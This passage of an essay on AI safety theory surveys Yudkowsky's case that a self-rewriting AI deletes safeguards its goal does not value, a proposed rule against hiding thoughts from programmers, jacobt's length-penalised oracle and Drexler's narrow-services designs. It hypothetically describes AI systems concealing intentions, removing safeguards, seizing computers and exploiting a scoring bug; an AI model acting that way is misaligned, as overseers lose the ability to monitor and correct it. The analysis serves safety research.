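so it needs a chance of only about 67 per cent. Both AIs have a reason to protect their goals, but the paperclip AI ignores the harm that a botched rewrite might do to people. With these made-up numbers, Friendliness makes an AI slower to grow.

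### Safeguards that the goal does not value

Yudkowsky argued against giving a seed AI another goal to supply the drive and adding Friendliness beside it as a list of things the AI must never do. He thought this would not work because a seed AI can rewrite any part of itself. A feature will last through many rewrites only if it appears in the AI's description of its own design and the AI sees it as desirable under its current goal. Otherwise, he wrote, the AI will eventually junk it "as dead code".

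Yudkowsky compared this with a faster method of sorting data. If someone replaces the method with a slower one, the AI will switch back as soon as it notices. If someone also deletes its memory of the faster method, it will invent the method again. By contrast, if a programmer adds code that makes the AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show, a young AI will believe it, but a more mature one that examines its own beliefs will find the anomaly and correct it. He concluded that a feature is stable only if the AI would produce it for itself. A feature that the AI can't yet produce is acceptable for a while, provided that the AI would produce it later.

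A Gödel machine could remove a safeguard without being hostile. Suppose its utility function counts only games of tic-tac-toe, and a separate routine stops it from using other people's computers. If the machine can prove that it would play more games without the routine, it deletes the routine, just as it would delete a slow search method. Now suppose the utility function also subtracts more for each computer taken than the extra games would add. The machine might still delete the routine to save time, but it would have no reason to take the computers.

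Phrasing the prohibition more strongly would not help. Yudkowsky used the word "injunction" for a rule that an agent follows even when its reasoning about the particular case favours breaking it. People benefit from such rules because temptation affects their judgement. Someone on a diet may do better with a rule against biscuits than by judging each biscuit separately. An AI with no craving for biscuits would not need the rule, because it could decide by knowing the calories. Making its rule unconditional makes it less sensitive to circumstances, but no harder to remove. If the designers add a second rule to protect the first, the AI needs a justification for that one too.

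Yudkowsky still thought that safeguards were possible if the AI agreed to them. His main example was a rule never to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A young Friendly AI could see that a later version of itself might go wrong, and that the later version might then want to hide this. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a later version goes wrong. A version that has gone wrong tries to hide something 90 per cent of the time, while a sound version has a good reason to do so 0.1 per cent of the time. Among versions that try to hide something, the proportion that have gone wrong is

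(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90 per cent

The present AI would therefore want to block every such attempt, including those that the later version considered justified, because that version's judgement might have failed. One way is to write a readable record of the AI's thoughts to storage that it can't alter. Any intention to hide something would then be recorded before the AI could act on it. This safeguard may slightly hamper a Friendly AI, but it is worth having if it hampers an unfriendly one much more.

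He did not want the rule to last forever, because he could imagine good reasons for a far more intelligent AI to conceal things. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably gone wrong. He tentatively proposed letting the AI ignore the rule once its intelligence was well above the human level. He thought an AI would lack the human tendency to overrate oneself when a rule is inconvenient.

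### Limits on the argument for consent

A safeguard needs the AI's consent only if the AI can tamper with it. The agent in RSI-Env could not modify its controller, so the controller did not depend on the agent's approval. But Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force, since a method that worked on a weak AI might fail on a strong one. The break-ins METR reported are a reason to take his concern seriously. Outside controls are useful for present systems, but their strength depends on how the AI's abilities compare with what its guards can prevent.

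As Yudkowsky acknowledged, an AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about the consent rules, and one that is still Friendly enough to follow them may not need them. These safeguards help mainly when a sound AI sets them up in time to catch an unsound successor. If the programmers get the goal wrong at the start, there is never a sound AI to set them up.

His answer was that the AI should treat the goal the programmers write as evidence of what they think the goal ought to be, and revise it if they turn out to be mistaken. In his example, a programmer can give the AI a craving for ice cream by writing it into the code only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would also have worked. He therefore listed preserving current goals among the convergent instrumental goals that designers should avoid. Most other writers on the subject expected an AI to protect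 its goals exactly as they were.

Yudkowsky later replaced parts of this design. In 2001 he had hoped for an AI that shared the will of an idealised, altruistic human. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the AI should instead work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He also became less confident that an AI would cooperate with attempts to correct it. In 2015 he and three co-authors examined several ways to make an AI accept correction or being switched off, and found none that met all their requirements. These revisions concern what the goal should be and how to correct the AI, and do not affect the argument that a self-rewriting AI will discard a safeguard that its goal gives it no reason to keep.

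### A penalty on program length

Some writers have tried to avoid the problem of specifying Friendliness by limiting what the AI does. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, by the LessWrong user jacobt, describes a self-improving program for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding mathematical proofs or designing hardware. One small example is to find numbers from the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero. The answer 4, 5, −3 and −6 is easy to verify.

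The system has a set of sample problems and an optimiser, which is the program that tries to solve them. On each problem, the optimiser gets between 0 and 1 for its answer, minus a small charge for every computing step. A scoring program then rates the optimiser as a whole:

score = average performance − k × length of the optimiser in bits

The system repeatedly runs the optimiser on the task of writing a better version of itself. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the system halves the penalty for computing steps, which gives the optimiser more time on its next attempt.

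This penalty is the kind of pressure that the argument for shrinking requires, but jacobt included it to discourage lookup tables. Without it, the best optimiser would simply store the best answers that people had already found to the sample problems, and it would be useless for any new problem. The penalty is supposed to be larger for such a table than for a general method.

Whether it does so depends on the number and variety of the problems. Suppose that k is one millionth and that a stored answer takes 1,000 bits. A table with the right answer to every one of n problems scores

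1 − 0.001n

A general optimiser with an average performance of 0.9 and a length of 100,000 bits scores 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The table scores higher only if there are fewer than 200 problems. If the only problem were tic-tac-toe, Lomont's table would lose less than 0.002 for its 228 bytes, plus a little for the code that reads it. The same penalty can therefore produce either a minimal program or a general one, depending on the number of problems. jacobt did not know how to choose k, because a high value makes the optimiser too simple to be useful and a low one lets it memorise answers.

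The proposal's claim to safety therefore rests on the optimiser being short-sighted, not on it being small or specialised. Every rewrite has to raise the score immediately, so the optimiser can't give up performance now for more power later. jacobt thought the optimiser would have no reason to hide harmful code in its answers, and suggested disconnecting it from the internet while it worked.

One danger in the proposal comes from its penalty on program length. Suppose a bug gives a high score to any program that reads the computer's memory in a certain complicated pattern. An optimiser might store the pattern, but it might be shorter to write "do whatever makes the score variable a high number", which would require the optimiser to understand the computer that was scoring it. Commenters on the proposal thought more broadly that it might be easier to give a program a general ability to model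 the world and pursue goals than to write each useful behaviour separately, especially with a length penalty. They expected such a system to produce a self-improving optimiser early on, which might not be as short-sighted as the procedure that selected it.

Another commenter accepted that the system might be safe and asked how people would use it. People could have it model the real world from their observations, then ask it for a plan to achieve some goal in that model, which would turn a solver of mathematical problems into an agent with aims in the world. The commenter argued that this would be more effective than human planning, so the situation would be stable only while a careful project had a monopoly on the technology. jacobt regarded deliberate misuse as the biggest danger and had no firm solution.

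### Drexler's specialists

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had been thinking about narrow systems for longer. Around 1990, his doctoral adviser Marvin Minsky remarked to him that a machine with the goal of playing perfect chess might try to turn the resources of the universe into computers. Drexler did not give up on specialised AI, and in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) he considered what to do if AI began to improve itself rapidly before anyone knew how to make a powerful agent safe. He expected commercial and other pressures to make people use such systems anyway, so he looked for ways to use them with less risk.

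His method starts with an AI that can rewrite other AIs. Instead of asking for a more intelligent version, the developers ask for the smallest version that can still learn any subject and improve AI systems. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how briefly one can specify a program. The method then produces specialists in these steps:

1. The AI makes the smallest general learner it can.
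2. The developers give copies of this learner only the knowledge needed for particular subjects.
3. They can shrink each copy again, this time judging it only on its own subject, and remove its ability to learn.
4. They return it to the same stored state before every task, so it can't build up knowledge from one task to the next.

The first step removes facts because they take up space and a learner can acquire them later. A compact learner has no vocabulary, for example, and could not predict whether it would need English or Chinese. Drexler's 2015 report applies the same reasoning to plans. A specific plan for acting in the outside world has to contain facts about the world, which don't help with learning in general, so it should disappear too. A hostile AI might hide a plan in code that the learner needed. Drexler's answer was that the process could replace that code with new, shorter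 code for the same function, without anyone having to understand the old code.

In this design, the AI is at first both small and very general, as in Hutter's result that the shortest program for a large problem may contain a general prover. It becomes specialised later because people choose its lessons and tests. None of this requires the AI to have a goal of shrinking. The second shrinking can also remove the means of self-improvement, so a finished specialist would be much like the table in the tic-tac-toe case, though far more capable in its subject.

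A single specialist is usually of limited use, so Drexler would combine several. In his engineering example, one program discusses a design with the user and another turns the request into a physical specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a catalogue stores the good ones. He acknowledges that this brings back some of the danger, because safe specialists could together form a system with unlimited abilities. There is also no clear boundary between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, since both involve choosing means to an end.

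### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed this into a model of the whole AI industry, which he called comprehensive AI services. In this model, AI systems do more and more of the work of building other AI systems, which speeds up progress without any one system having to rewrite itself. A program that designs a translator is separate from the translator, and people can test the translator before anyone uses it. Together, the systems can provide any service a general AI could, including developing new ones.

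Drexler argued that strong optimisation makes a system narrower, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program will not plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would use computing resources without improving its translations. Developers who want a narrower system can charge it more for computing resources than they really cost. He joked that optimised parts of such a system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

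He also answered Minsky's remark. Convergent instrumental goals matter for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but most practical tasks are limited in both. The task of translating a sentence ends when the sentence is translated, however intelligent the translator is, and seizing computers would waste resources. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even a very intelligent system can have a limited goal.

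A narrow task may still require broad knowledge. Some knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, for example, helps a program translate well. Google trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages with 278 million parameters, no more than it had used for one pair, and the results were reasonably close to those of the best single-pair systems. Drexler took translation as evidence that a system could have broad knowledge without taking on wider goals. This makes the 2019 proposal more practical than one that depends on limiting a system's knowledge, but it also means the specialist is no longer a minimal program. A program with that much knowledge could be useful for other tasks if someone connected it to different inputs.

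Drexler's proposal also includes something like Friendliness. Developers could train a model on law, fiction, news and other records of human opinion to predict which actions people would approve of. Other systems could then use this model to check their plans. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would discard this kind of separate safeguard. But in Drexler's arrangement, the planner need not have access to the code that checks it, so it can't remove the check merely because its task gives it no reason to keep it.

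### The demand for general systems

Drexler thought there was little practical reason to build a general, self-modifying agent if services could do the same work. But he expected people to build one anyway "unless actively prevented", because so many wanted to. Advanced services would make this easier, since someone could ask them to design such an agent. He also imagined a learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. Building a system from narrow components therefore gives little protection if its owner gives it an open-ended goal.

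Cost can also favour general systems when there are many tasks, although Drexler is right that an unused ability is wasteful in a program with only one. Suppose a specialist costs 10 million dollars to train and a general model costs a billion. Training specialists for 200 different tasks would then cost two billion dollars, twice as much as the general model. The Darwin Gödel Machine used general language models although its only task was coding, because such models already existed. A general model may still cost more to run on each task, so developers may later distil specialists from it, but they would still have built the general model first.

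In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky rejected narrowness as a long-term solution. He thought methods that relied on an AI having limited intelligence might work well at first but would eventually fail, and his advice was to "build minds, not tools". Drexler's proposals directly challenge this advice. They seem more convincing while careful developers control the strongest systems than in a world where anyone can combine the parts.

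Participants in a LessWrong exchange debated whether a useful tool could become dangerous through gradual improvement. One suggested that programmers tend to call software intelligent when it does what they want, so Friendliness might come with successful development. Another replied that this was easy to check in single-purpose programs, such as Apple's Siri, but that a general AI would have to get every part of human values right. A sceptic then asked at what point Google Maps would threaten humanity if someone gradually turned it into a seed AI, and why its developers wouldn't skip that step.

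One participant replied that the danger would begin when the program tried to improve itself, or when it became general enough to realise that rewriting itself would give faster search results. They thought that people who imagined a harmless general intelligence were imagining one that was not very general. Another pointed out that the mapping service already had cars photographing streets, satellite images, and maps of the insides of buildings. A more ambitious version might try to watch the whole world to keep its maps up to date.

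These replies describe dangerous features but don't specify when they would appear. That depends on which goal the developers give the program. Finding the quickest route on a given map is a limited task that requires no knowledge beyond the map. Keeping the map accurate is an endless task, and it requires keeping up with a world that changes in ways no fixed program can anticipate. Developers could move from the first goal to the second for ordinary commercial reasons, adding one useful feature at a time, so they might not recognise that they were taking the step they were supposed to avoid.

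A third participant doubted that the change could be gradual, because small edits to a program can greatly change what it does. In that case, tests on the last harmless version might give its developers little warning about the next one.
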